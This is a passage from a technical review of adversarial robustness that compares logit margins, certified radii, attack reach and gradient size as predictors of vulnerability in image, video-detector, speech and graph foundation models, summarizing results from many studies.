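d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) exactly when d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂),

where d_in is the input margin and d_out the logit margin. Only the order matters. Three images with input margins of 2, 5 and 9 gray levels could have logit margins of 0.3, 0.4 and 6.

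They proved that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every attack budget, some cutoff on the logit margin separates the inputs an attacker can flip from the rest. In a consistent model, the cutoff can be the logit margin of the flippable input with the largest input margin. Every other flippable input has a logit margin at or below this value, and every robust input has one above it. In an inconsistent model, image A might have a logit margin of 1 and flip at 6 gray levels, while image B has a logit margin of 2 and flips at 3. With a budget of 3 gray levels, the attacker can flip only B, but any cutoff high enough to include B also includes A.

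By the flip-budget formula m/κ, a model is margin-consistent if its gain is the same for every input. Ngnawé and colleagues similarly hypothesize that the layers before the last one preserve distances locally up to a constant factor (a local isometry), at least in the direction of the boundary. The factor must also be about the same for all images, or it could change their order by margin. They measured how far each image's internal representation was from that of its closest adversarial example. This distance correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

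They tested the same 32 adversarially trained networks whose clean and robust accuracy correlate, using FAB with no limit on its budget to estimate the input margins of 10,000 test images. The table shows the Kendall correlation between these margins and two scores that take less compute. The last column shows the share of robust images that each score wrongly flags when its cutoff is set to catch 95% of the images that an attacker can flip at 8 gray levels.

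| Networks | Score | Kendall correlation | Robust images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 CIFAR-10 networks | Logit margin | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13% to 33% |
| 13 CIFAR-100 networks | Logit margin | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10, MMA training | Logit margin | 0.28 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, MMA training | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 margin method | Logit margin | 0.43 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 margin method | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 33% |

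A Kendall correlation of 0.75 means that the two margins rank about 87% of image pairs in the same order. At 0.28, they do so for only 64%, compared with 50% by chance.

Both exceptions come from training methods designed to enlarge input margins. They may arise because these methods push the boundary away from the images without increasing the logit gaps proportionally, so the gain varies more from image to image. Dividing each logit gap by the distance between the two classes' weights gives the exact distance to the boundary in the last layer's input, but this raised the correlations only to 0.32 and 0.45.

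The pseudo-margin worked better. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small five-layer network to predict an image's input margin from the classifier's internal representation. They used 5,000 training images with known input margins, holding back 1,000 to check the network's progress. The improvement shows that these classifiers' representations contain information about the distance to the boundary that the logit margin does not capture. Producing the training data still requires attacking thousands of images, but afterwards computing the pseudo-margin for a new image takes only one run of the classifier and the small network.

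A consistent model also takes less computation to test for robustness. A tester can attack 500 random images, find the logit margin that best separates those whose predictions flipped from the rest, and use it as a threshold to estimate robust accuracy on the whole test set. The estimates were accurate for the consistent networks, but not for the two exceptions. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also describes the logit margin as a common score for choosing which training images to attack.

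We can conclude little about ordinary networks from these results. If an attacker can change an ordinary network's prediction on every image within the usual perturbation budget, there are no robust images to identify by their logit margins.

### The same logit margin in different networks

A cutoff that works for one network can be useless for another. Catching 95% of the vulnerable images at 8 gray levels requires a cutoff of 1.69 for one of Ngnawé and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks and 11.04 for another. An image with a logit margin of 5 would pass in the first network and be flagged in the second. Part of the difference may come from the scale of the logits, which a developer can change without changing any predicted class.

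How well the logit margin ranks a network's inputs also does not indicate how robust the network is. One CIFAR-100 network has a Kendall correlation of 0.83 and a robust accuracy of 19%, while a CIFAR-10 network with a lower correlation, 0.74, has a robust accuracy of 67%.

Ordinary networks tend to have larger logit margins than adversarially trained ones, yet they are easier to attack. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 both ways, three times each. The ordinary networks averaged 94.5% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under the first two attacks in AutoAttack. The adversarially trained networks averaged 74.0% clean and 41.5% robust accuracy, but their logit margins were much smaller, with many near zero and few above 5.

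Within the adversarially trained networks, images with larger logit margins were much more likely to withstand the attack, as margin consistency would suggest. The two findings are compatible because adversarial training lowers both the margin and the gain, which is the amount of margin an attacker can remove per gray level. If an image has a margin of 10 and a gain of 10 in an ordinary network, its predicted class changes at 1 gray level. If adversarial training cuts the margin to 2 and the gain to 0.2, the predicted class changes at 10 gray levels.

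Small logit margins alone don't make a network robust. Seguin and colleagues showed this with distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce a "teacher" network's logits. Students that copied an adversarially trained teacher using only unaltered images reached 30.4% robust accuracy. The researchers then kept this teacher's logit values for each image, and therefore its logit margins, but reassigned the values to match an ordinary teacher's ranking of the classes. Students trained on these rearranged logits had 87.9% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. To become robust, the students needed the robust teacher's ranking of the classes for each image.

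Adversarially trained networks with larger logit margins are sometimes more robust. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) studied methods that concentrate on training images near the decision boundary. Most of these methods beat standard adversarial training under PGD but did worse under AutoAttack. They also left the logit margins of attacked training images clustered around zero, even for images that standard adversarial training handles easily. A new loss that raised the small margins without lowering the large ones gave higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack than standard adversarial training. However, margins on attacked images are closer to a direct test of robustness than margins on clean images, because a positive margin on an attacked image means that the attack failed.

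### The smallest margin and the average margin

Wu and Yu argue in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that ordinary training increases the minimum margin, the distance from the boundary to the closest training example, but reduces the average margin. They measure distance in input space, so the scale of the logits doesn't matter, and they count the distance as negative for misclassified examples.

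For example, suppose nine-tenths of a class's examples lie at the point (3, 0) and the rest at (0.5, 2), with the other class at the opposite points, (−3, 0) and (−0.5, −2). A vertical boundary through the origin gives margins of 3 and 0.5, for an average of 2.75. Tilting the boundary by 51 degrees gives every example a margin of 1.87, which is the highest possible minimum but a lower average. Both boundaries classify every example correctly, but an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 2 can flip a tenth of the examples under the first boundary and all of them under the second.

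Wu and Yu looked for this effect in a linear classifier that tells handwritten zeros from ones. A straight boundary can separate these digits perfectly, so gradient descent, the usual training procedure, provably approaches the boundary with the largest minimum margin. The minimum margin did rise throughout training, but the average margin fell sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling. They found the same pattern in six models with more classes, after training a linear classifier, a network with one hidden layer and a convolutional network on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

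For the nonlinear networks, they had to estimate the margins, using 500 images at a time. They divided the gap between logits by the steepest slope found at random points around each image. The estimates could be too high, because random sampling can miss the steepest slope, or too low, because the slope along the path to the boundary is usually gentler than the steepest one nearby.

They then retrained the networks, penalizing small margins in the last layer's input and limiting how much each layer can stretch distances. The table compares this method on MNIST with ordinary training and with the stretching limit alone. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD attacks with ℓ2 budgets of 1 and 2.

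| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 1 | Robust accuracy, budget 2 | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Ordinary | 98.2% | 49.2% | 5.1% | 0.80 |
| One hidden layer | Constraint only | 96.0% | 80.6% | 34.1% | 1.36 |
| One hidden layer | Constraint and margin penalty | 96.0% | 81.0% | 38.4% | 1.41 |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 99.1% | 90.5% | 87.5% | 1.01 |
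| Convolutional | Constraint only | 99.3% | 87.8% | 27.0% | 1.34 |
| Convolutional | Constraint and margin penalty | 99.3% | 97.6% | 97.3% | 1.40 |

Among the networks with one hidden layer, those with a higher average margin also tend to have higher robust accuracy. Most of the gain comes from the constraint, and the margin penalty adds only a little.

The convolutional results are hard to believe. If 87.5% of the images withstood changes of size 2, the ordinary network's average margin would be at least about 1.7, but Wu and Yu estimated 1.01. Gilmer and colleagues found that an ordinary MNIST network's errors were only 1.3 away from the images on average. Robust accuracy also barely falls when the allowed change doubles, which often means that the attack is failing. The 97.3% for the last network may be inflated for the same reason.

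### Margins on the training images

A much larger study, *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), connects large margins with overfitting. The researchers trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight choices such as the architecture, the training method and the use of extra data. They measured the margin on training images as the model's probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for any other class. They compared this margin with the robust generalization gap, which is accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack on the training images minus the same accuracy on the test images.

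The average margin on attacked training images had a Kendall correlation of 0.79 with this gap, so networks with larger margins tended to lose more robustness on new images. On unaltered training images, the correlation was only 0.24. Some networks withstood every attack on the training images, but none exceeded 65% robust accuracy on the test images. A network that has nearly memorized its attacked training images has large margins on them and a large gap.

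A network can have a larger gap between its training and test robust accuracy and still be harder to attack. A network with 95% robust accuracy in training and 50% in testing has a gap of 45 points, but it is much harder to attack than one with 30% and 29%, where the gap is 1 point. The best test results came from networks with a moderate loss on attacked training images, between 0.5 and 1.0. Below that range, fitting the training images more closely tended to make test results worse.

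The margin also added little information beyond the training loss. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses on attacked training images, the correlation between margin and gap fell from 0.79 to 0.13. They also note earlier work in which standard adversarial training and TRADES gave similar robustness but very different margin distributions.

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) found that large margins often had no strong correlation with test error, even without an attacker. A normalized measure may be a better predictor. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg et al., 2026) derived a normalized measure of stability from the output margin, and in its experiments stability rose with model size and correlated with test performance.

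### A larger margin in the wrong place

Kumar and Mishra tried to defend GFT by enlarging its margins, but made it easier to attack. They retrained its encoder and codebook together on Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, to move representations away from the points where the nearest codebook entry changes. The attack was not realizable because it changed the representations directly, with an ℓ2 budget of 4.

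| | Original GFT | Retrained GFT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Mean margin | 0.521 | 0.771 |
| Median budget to switch an entry | 1.380 | 1.383 |
| Mean budget to switch an entry | 1.456 | 2.044 |
| Entries switched at budget 4 | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Attack success at budget 4 | 0.461 | 0.589 |

The mean margin rose by almost half while clean accuracy stayed practically the same, but accuracy under attack fell from about 42% to 32%. One reason the defense didn't help is that the median switching budget hardly changed. The increase in the mean came largely from representations that were already harder to switch. The attacker's budget was also almost three times the median, so nearly every entry still switched.

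That explains why attack success didn't fall. According to Kumar and Mishra, it rose because retraining moved the codebook entries farther apart, so each switch changed the decoder's input more. In the original model, a switch often led to a similar entry and left the predicted class unchanged. The defense increased how far an input had to move to switch entries, but attack success depends on how far it has to move to change the predicted class.

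The test covers one dataset and reports attack success at one budget. With a budget below about 1.4, fewer than half the entries would switch in either version, and the comparison could give a different result.

### When a margin guarantees robustness

A logit margin does guarantee robustness if the network has a known Lipschitz bound, a cap on how fast its output can change as the input changes. Suppose no logit can change by more than L per unit of budget. With a budget of B, the attacker can lower the top logit by at most LB and raise any other by at most LB, which closes the gap between them by at most 2LB. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as 2LB is smaller than the logit margin m. The certified radius, the budget up to which this proof holds, is

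m/(2L).

If the margin is 1.5 and each logit can change by at most 0.1 per gray level, no attack below 7.5 gray levels can succeed. *FragileFlow* (2026) proves that the top class stays on top if every logit changes by less than half the margin. Kanai and colleagues give each logit its own cap instead of a shared cap L, so the sum of two caps replaces 2L.

Other kinds of cap give larger radii. If L caps the ℓ2 length of the change in the whole list of logits per unit of input change, the attacker cannot move two logits by the full amount at once. The most damaging change of length r lowers one logit by r/√2 and raises another by r/√2, closing the gap by √2 × r, so the certified radius is m/(√2L). *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) uses the difference between two logits directly, and if that difference can change by at most L per unit of input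 change, the radius is m/L. This is the flip-budget formula m/κ with the gain replaced by its highest possible value, so it can underestimate the radius but never overestimate it.

A tester can compare certified radii between networks because, unlike logit margins, they do not change when the logits are rescaled. For any budget B, a network's robust accuracy is at least the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly with a certified radius above B. A network with a lower share could still be more robust, because its true flip budgets may be far above its certified radii.

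Ngnawé and colleagues point out that a Lipschitz bound does not make a network margin-consistent. Suppose the difference between two logits can change by at most 1 per gray level. Image A has a logit margin of 1 and flips at 5 gray levels, while image B has a logit margin of 2 and flips at 2. The bound certifies that A cannot flip below 1 gray level and B cannot flip below 2. Both certificates are correct, but they rank the images in the wrong order, since A is harder to attack.

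The same cap can help detect attacks. Before an attack changes the prediction, the new class's logit is no higher than the original class's. An attack with a budget of B can therefore put the new class ahead by at most 2LB. With a cap of 0.1 and a budget of 8 gray levels, the altered image has a logit margin of at most 1.6. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses this principle to detect attacked inputs. A detector that flags every margin up to 1.6 would also flag any unaltered image with a margin that small.

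A useful value of L is hard to find. No known algorithm quickly computes the smallest valid cap for every deep network. Multiplying the caps of the separate layers gives a valid cap, but it is often so large that the certified radius is close to zero. Estimates from random sampling, like Wu and Yu's, are more realistic but don't guarantee a radius. Neither does Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's adjusted margin, which subtracts the largest shift that the straight-line approximation predicts. Some developers instead build networks whose layers cannot stretch distances, which fixes L at 1 in advance. GFT has no finite cap, because an arbitrarily small change can switch a codebook entry and make the output jump.

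## How much depends on how far an attack can move the score?

Two detectors performed almost equally well on unattacked clips from a general benchmark of AI-generated video. With thresholds set to flag 5% of real clips by mistake, STREAM caught 93.0% of the generated clips and Tau-Anchor caught 93.5%. Cakiroglu and colleagues, who developed Tau-Anchor, then attacked the generated clips by changing each pixel by up to 2 gray levels. STREAM caught none of the attacked clips, while Tau-Anchor still caught 93.1%. To explain such differences, they compared each clip's margin with the attack's reach, which is the farthest the attack can move the score.

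### When a clip keeps its label

A detector flags a clip as generated if its score is at or above the threshold. A flagged clip's margin is its score minus the threshold, and the clip stays flagged exactly when

margin ≥ reach.

An attacker can also "frame" a real clip by raising its score until the detector flags it. The same comparison applies, except that the clip is safe only if its margin exceeds the attack's reach, because a score equal to the threshold counts as flagged.

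The condition is true by definition, since the reach is the furthest an attacker can move the score. It is useful only if a tester can predict the reach without running every attack. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that testers can do this for detectors built on Δ-CLIP, an image encoder pretrained on attacked images. When the attack budget rose from 1 to 4 gray levels, the median clip's reach under PGD grew by a factor of 3.8 to 4.4, nearly in proportion. Dividing a clip's margin by its reach at 1 gray level therefore gives its break budget. This is the flip budget m/κ with the measured reach in place of the gain κ.

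Suppose a generated clip scores 2.4 above the threshold, and an attack of 1 gray level lowers the score by 0.4. The clip's break budget is then 2.4/0.4 = 6 gray levels. An attack of 4 gray levels should lower the score by about 1.6, which leaves the clip flagged. An attack of 7 should lower it by 2.8, so the clip is no longer flagged.

Cakiroglu and colleagues used only attacks of 1 gray level to predict the share of clips that would break at 4 gray levels, and their predictions were accurate to within 11 percentage points. For Tau-Anchor, they predicted that 25% of the flagged political clips would break, and 24% did. For a model with the same encoder but trained with Mądry and colleagues' objective, they predicted 23% and measured 29%. PGD can miss the most damaging change, so it may underestimate how far an attack can move the score and overestimate how many clips survive. In a test at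 8 gray levels on the general benchmark, the condition correctly predicted whether a clip would break for 82.1% of Tau-Anchor's clips, and all the errors were clips that broke after being predicted to survive.

On political video, the median break budget for hiding a generated clip was 5.3 to 8.4 gray levels for the detectors built on Δ-CLIP, but only 0.08 for STREAM. The smallest change an attacker can make to a stored pixel is one gray level, which is far more than is needed to hide a typical clip from STREAM.

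STREAM reads the compressed video file, much of which consists of motion vectors. Each vector links a block of pixels to its best match in the previous frame. If an attacker changes both frames by up to ε per pixel, the average mismatch between two blocks changes by at most 2ε, so the best match stays the best if it beats the runner-up by more than 4ε. Its median lead was only 0.15 to 0.34 gray levels, and at ε = 1 gray level, only 5% to 11% of blocks were guaranteed to keep their vectors. A tiny attack can therefore change many motion vectors at once and move the score of a detector that relies on them a long way.

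### Reach varies more than margin

Cakiroglu and colleagues concluded that reach matters more than margin, and their measurements on the general benchmark show why. The first four detectors in the table are each a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, and the first three use the same encoder architecture.

| Detector | Generated clips caught, clean | Caught at 4 gray levels | Median margin | Median reach at 1 gray level | Median break budget |
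|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 77.6% | 0% | 0.019 | 0.2962 | 0.06 |
| CLIP, adversarially fine-tuned at 2 gray levels | 77.7% | 14.1% | 0.016 | 0.0093 | 1.7 |
| CLIP, adversarially fine-tuned at 4 gray levels | 78.5% | 33.5% | 0.021 | 0.0062 | 3.9 |
| Δ-CLIP | 71.7% | 57.4% | 0.022 | 0.0022 | 10.7 |
| Tau-Anchor (Δ-CLIP fine-tuned on video) | 93.5% | 88.3% | 0.268 | 0.0234 | 10.0 |

The three CLIP detectors each catch about 78% of unaltered fakes and have similar margins, so a developer couldn't use either number to choose between them. Yet under attacks of 4 gray levels, one detector catches no fakes and another catches a third of them. The margin hardly changes between ordinary CLIP and Δ-CLIP, but the reach, which is how far an attack can move the score, shrinks by a factor of 132.

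Fine-tuning Δ-CLIP into Tau-Anchor increased the median margin 12-fold, but it also increased the median reach 11-fold, so the median break budget stayed near 10. A developer who looked only at the margin would have expected a large gain in robustness.

Margins still matter for the clips closest to the threshold, which break first. Under attacks of 4 gray levels, Tau-Anchor still catches 94% of the fakes it catches without an attack, compared with 80% for the frozen Δ-CLIP detector, although their medians are similar. Tau-Anchor's training penalizes small margins on attacked fakes. When Cakiroglu and colleagues removed this penalty, the median break budget on political clips fell only from 7.7 to 7.6 gray levels, but the 10th percentile fell from 3.0 to 1.9. Without the penalty, attacks of 4 gray levels hid 9.3 percentage points more of the fakes.

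A tester has to attack a model to measure its reach, so reach and attack success agree partly because of how reach is measured. Kumar and Mishra give the same warning about gain in graph models, where gain tracks the success of realizable attacks but headroom does not.

### Movement and margin in speech models

Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, tried to reduce an attack's effect on a model before knowing what task the model would perform. They used large networks pretrained on speech. For each new task, a developer leaves the network unchanged and trains only a weighted mix of its layers and a linear classifier. The prediction cannot change if

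movement < margin,

where movement is how far the attack shifts the mixed representation, and margin is the distance from the unaltered representation to the nearest decision boundary.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it uses total movement, including movement that doesn't approach the boundary. For example, a representation with a margin of 1 can move 3 units parallel to the boundary and keep its label. In Cakiroglu and colleagues' detectors, attacks moved the representation six to seven times as far in total as they moved it toward the threshold.

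In stage 1 of the method, Mousavi and colleagues attacked 100 hours of unlabelled speech and retrained the network so that its layers moved less, with most weight on the layers that moved most. A weighted average of layers cannot move farther than the layer that moves most, so reducing the largest movements protects any average that a later task might use. The training objective also keeps the representations of unaltered speech close to the originals.

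Stage 2 enlarges the margin after the developer has trained a classifier for the task. It adjusts only the classifier, using unaltered recordings. The objective uses the geometric distance to the boundary, so multiplying the logits by a constant does not improve it.

The table shows the results for Wav2Vec2, one of the three networks tested. The attacker could add noise with an ℓ2 size of about 3% of the recording's, and a recording counted as robust only if four different attacks all failed.

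| Task | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, robust | Stage 1, clean | Stage 1, robust | Both stages, clean | Both stages, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting | 95.2% | 5.5% | 93.7% | 62.2% | 92.3% | 67.4% |
| Recognizing a command's intent | 94.1% | 2.7% | 92.8% | 61.0% | 91.6% | 66.7% |
| Speaker identification | 87.6% | 0.5% | 84.4% | 34.8% | 83.6% | 37.7% |
| Emotion recognition | 67.5% | 0.8% | 65.2% | 26.5% | 64.0% | 29.6% |

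Across the three networks, Stage 1 raised robust accuracy by an average of 46.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points. Stage 2 raised robust accuracy by another 4.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by another 1.1 points.

These gains don't show that movement matters more than ten times as much as margin, because Stage 1 retrained the whole network on attacked speech, while Stage 2 could only shift linear boundaries. Stage 1 also enlarged the margins, accounting for about two-thirds of the total increase in the 10th-percentile margin on Wav2Vec2.

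A larger reduction in movement can come with lower robust accuracy. When Mousavi and colleagues dropped the requirement to preserve the original representations, movement fell by 93% instead of 82%, but robust accuracy was 30.3 points lower than with the full Stage 1. A network can reduce movement by shrinking all its representations, but this also brings inputs closer together and closer to the boundaries. The researchers therefore treat movement and margin as directional diagnostics, which indicate whether a change is likely to help, rather than as predictors of robust accuracy.

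Tasks with similar clean accuracy again differed in robustness. With both stages applied to WavLM, another of the networks, keyword spotting had 93.1% clean accuracy and 71.6% robust accuracy, while speaker identification had 90.9% clean accuracy and 44.4% robust accuracy.

### Gradient size and image size

Researchers were using the size of the loss gradient as a measure of gain years before these studies. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* explains why it might grow with the number of input values, d. Before training, developers usually give the weights random values with a typical size of about 1/√d, which keeps the network's signals from growing with the size of the input. By Goodfellow and colleagues' formula, an attack of ε per value then moves the score of a single unit by about

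ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.

Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that the attacker's effect would grow in proportion to d, because they did not account for the smaller weights. Enlarging an image from 32 to 256 pixels per side multiplies d by 64 but the attacker's effect by only 8.

The same paper reports a test on CIFAR-10 images enlarged by copying pixels, which adds no information. Networks trained on the larger images had the same clean accuracy but were easier to attack, and their gradients grew in proportion to √d. Adversarial training weakened this effect and, when strong enough, removed it. Continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could raise clean accuracy by a few more points, but the gradients grew considerably and the networks became much more vulnerable.

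Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, repeated the comparison with images that gain real detail at higher resolutions. They trained 192 networks on two collections of photographs and one of AI-generated images, at sizes from 64 to 400 pixels per side. Attacks on larger images generally needed smaller changes per pixel. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that classified vegetable seeds, a root-mean-square change of about 4.0 gray levels was enough to fool the network on 90% of the 64-pixel images, compared with 1.7 for the 400-pixel images.

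However, the total ℓ2 length of that change rose from about 1.7 to 4.6 on a 0–1 pixel scale, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. Larger images are therefore easier to attack when the budget limits the average change per pixel, but this network became harder to attack when the budget limits the total length. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from image geometry or network design.

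Ordinary networks have much larger gradients than adversarially trained ones. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compares two versions of Swin-B, a vision transformer, on ImageNet. The ordinary version had 84.8% clean accuracy, 0% robust accuracy at 4 gray levels and an average gradient size of 3,892. The adversarially trained version had 76.9% clean accuracy, 56.2% robust accuracy and an average gradient size of 37.

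They then trained a Swin-B on unaltered images with a penalty on large gradients. This gave it almost the same robust accuracy as adversarial training for small attacks, with a gap that widened as the budget grew:

| Budget | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| 1 gray level | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| 2 gray levels | 66.2% | 67.4% |
| 4 gray levels | 51.6% | 56.1% |

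We would expect this widening gap if the gradient describes the network accurately only near the original image. The penalty also worked poorly on a ResNet-50 whose units switch on and off abruptly, but it worked well after Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced them with smooth units.

The loss gradient is still only a rough measure of gain. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* points out that the loss and the logit margin both depend on the scale of the weights, although the model's decisions do not.

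### Pixels that carry no information

Extra input values might raise both clean accuracy and vulnerability. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) spread the pixels of CIFAR-10 images over a grid five times as wide and tall and filled the gaps with a constant, so only 4% of the resulting pixels came from the original image. A ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%, which the researchers attribute to easier optimization. But the starting accuracy was low, since Seguin and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18s averaged 94.5% on the same dataset without added pixels.

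Bai and colleagues measured only a tiny drop in robustness, although they describe it as the trade-off for the gain. At 8 gray levels, accuracy fell from 0.07% to 0.00% under PGD and from 0.01% to 0.00% under AutoAttack. Both networks had almost no robustness to changes that large, so a fair comparison would need much weaker attacks.

Their evidence about where the vulnerability lies is more informative. After each attack, they reset the inserted pixels to their original constant and left the changes to the image's own pixels in place. Accuracy recovered to 88.1% after PGD and 86.3% after AutoAttack, so the attacks had worked mainly through the inserted pixels. They conclude that the network's loss rises steeply when the inserted pixels change because those pixels never vary during training.

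The attacker did not know that the inserted pixels would be reset, so the 88.1% does not measure robust accuracy. An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so an attacker who knew about the reset could still use the full budget on every original pixel and look for changes that still work after it. The recovery also depended on the spacing of the grid. When the grid was only twice as wide and tall, clean accuracy was 95.1%, but accuracy after PGD was just 0.01% even with the inserted pixels reset. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how the steps of the network's first filter line up with the grid.

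Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, had already shown how unused directions can become a weakness. If the training data never vary in some direction from zero, the weights for that direction don't affect the training loss, so training leaves them at their random starting values. An attacker can then use them. In a two-layer network, the gradient in the unused directions is very likely to be at least

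√(½ × share of units active × share of directions unused).

With half the units active and 96% of the directions unused, this is about 0.49. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones reduces the problem. The proof doesn't cover convolutional networks such as ResNet-18, whose filters slide over both original and inserted pixels.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that these leftover weights stop mattering if training continues until the network converges. They propose a different cause. In their model, each cluster of examples is slightly offset in the extra dimensions, and the network learns to use the offsets. They proved that a two-layer network can still classify ordinary inputs correctly while the change needed to fool it shrinks as the number of extra dimensions grows, and that under ℓ∞ this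 change shrinks toward zero. Real images have many extra dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, but Haldar and colleagues estimate that the images vary locally in only about 9 to 32 directions.

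## Does headroom order attack success in graph foundation models?

Kumar and Mishra tested both headroom and gain on six graph models. Headroom at first seemed to predict attack success across models and datasets, but the relationship disappeared when they counted only attacks that someone outside the model could carry out.

### Six models and what an attacker can edit

A graph neural network classifies a node by combining its features with those of its neighbors. In the citation network Cora, the classes are the papers' research topics. A model trained on one graph usually can't be used on another, because the features and classes differ. Developers train graph foundation models to work on many graphs. The survey *Graph Foundation Models* (2025) describes the aim as broad transfer across tasks and domains. A graph foundation model first converts any graph into a common kind of representation,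 which its decoder takes as input.

Kumar and Mishra chose six public models that build this representation in different ways:

- **OpenGraph and AnyGraph** start from the pattern of edges. Xia, Kao and Huang (2024), in *OpenGraph*, compress the table of edges with singular value decomposition, which keeps the strongest patterns in a table, and a transformer reads the result. *AnyGraph* (2024) reports tests of a related model on 38 graph datasets.
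- **GraphAny** makes several simple predictions, each calculated directly from a formula, and combines them. According to *Fully-inductive Node Classification on Arbitrary Graphs* (2024), only the small module that combines them needs training, so a model trained on one graph can be used on any other.
- **ZeroG and OFA** work with text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ZeroG*, encode each node's text and each class description with the same language model, then choose the class most similar to the node. OFA, from *One for All* (2023), also compares nodes with class descriptions.
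- **GFT**, the codebook model whose retraining backfired, treats small tree-shaped patterns in a graph as entries in a shared vocabulary, as *GFT* (2024) explains.

For each model, the table shows what the attacker edits and the range of attack success across datasets, counting only the strongest attack on each dataset.

| Model | What the attacker edits | Datasets | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
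| GraphAny | Node features | 9 | 0.43 to 0.98 |
| AnyGraph | Edges | 6 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| OpenGraph | Edges | 3 | 0.04 to 0.30 |
| OFA | Class descriptions | 2 | 0.54 to 0.63 |
| ZeroG | Class descriptions | 5 | 0.00 to 0.69 |
| GFT | Internal representation (not realizable) | 4 | 0.04 to 0.71 |

The datasets include citation networks, online shops, web pages and social networks, and the largest has about 170,000 nodes. AnyGraph predicts missing edges, so its score is the share of true edges among its top 20 suggestions rather than accuracy.

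GraphAny was the easiest to attack. On Cora, changing about four feature values per node removed 52% of its correct predictions, whereas random changes of this kind removed 2% to 5%. But the attacker could alter any node or edge and did not have to hide the changes, so Kumar and Mishra treat these figures as upper limits on what a real attacker could do. They also replaced OFA's trained decoder with a simpler text comparison, which makes the OFA results less certain.

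### A headroom rule across 29 cells

Across 29 model-dataset pairs, Kumar and Mishra compared headroom with the highest success that any attack achieved at any budget they tried. The Spearman correlation was −0.53 (95% interval −0.80 to −0.16), so pairs with more headroom tended to lose a smaller share of their correct predictions. Clean accuracy alone, without subtracting the accuracy of random guessing, gave a weaker correlation.

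Headroom also gives some indication of which cells lost more than half their correct predictions to an attack. If you pick one such cell and one other cell at random, the one with less headroom is the more vulnerable 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A rule like this is most useful for a model that nobody has attacked yet. To test how it would do there, Kumar and Mishra fitted a straight line to five of the six models and used it to predict attack success for the sixth, repeating this for each model in turn. The line sloped downward every time, so the direction didn't depend on any single model.

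When one model was left out at a time, the predictions were off by 0.31 on average, worse than the 0.28 error from predicting the overall average for every cell. The correlation between predicted and actual attack success was 0.22. Leaving out one kind of dataset at a time instead gave an average error of 0.26 and a correlation of 0.45. So even before the correlation disappeared, a developer could not have used headroom to predict how vulnerable a new model would be.

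### What happened on realizable attacks

The strongest attack changed the model's internal representation directly in 11 of the 29 cells, which were all the cells for GFT, OFA and ZeroG. For the two text models, Kumar and Mishra also measured how much an attacker could achieve by making at most eight word changes to each class description.

| Model | Dataset | Direct change to the representation | Edited class descriptions |
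|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroG | Cora | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| ZeroG | Citeseer | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| ZeroG | PubMed | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| ZeroG | Instagram | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| ZeroG | Reddit | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| OFA | Cora | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| OFA | PubMed | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Average attack success over these seven cells falls from 0.96 to 0.39. The higher figure is weak evidence about the tasks, because a large enough change to a representation will defeat almost any classifier. Kumar and Mishra confirmed this on nine ordinary graph networks, where a change of 48% to 70% of the representation's size was enough to remove more than half of each network's correct predictions.

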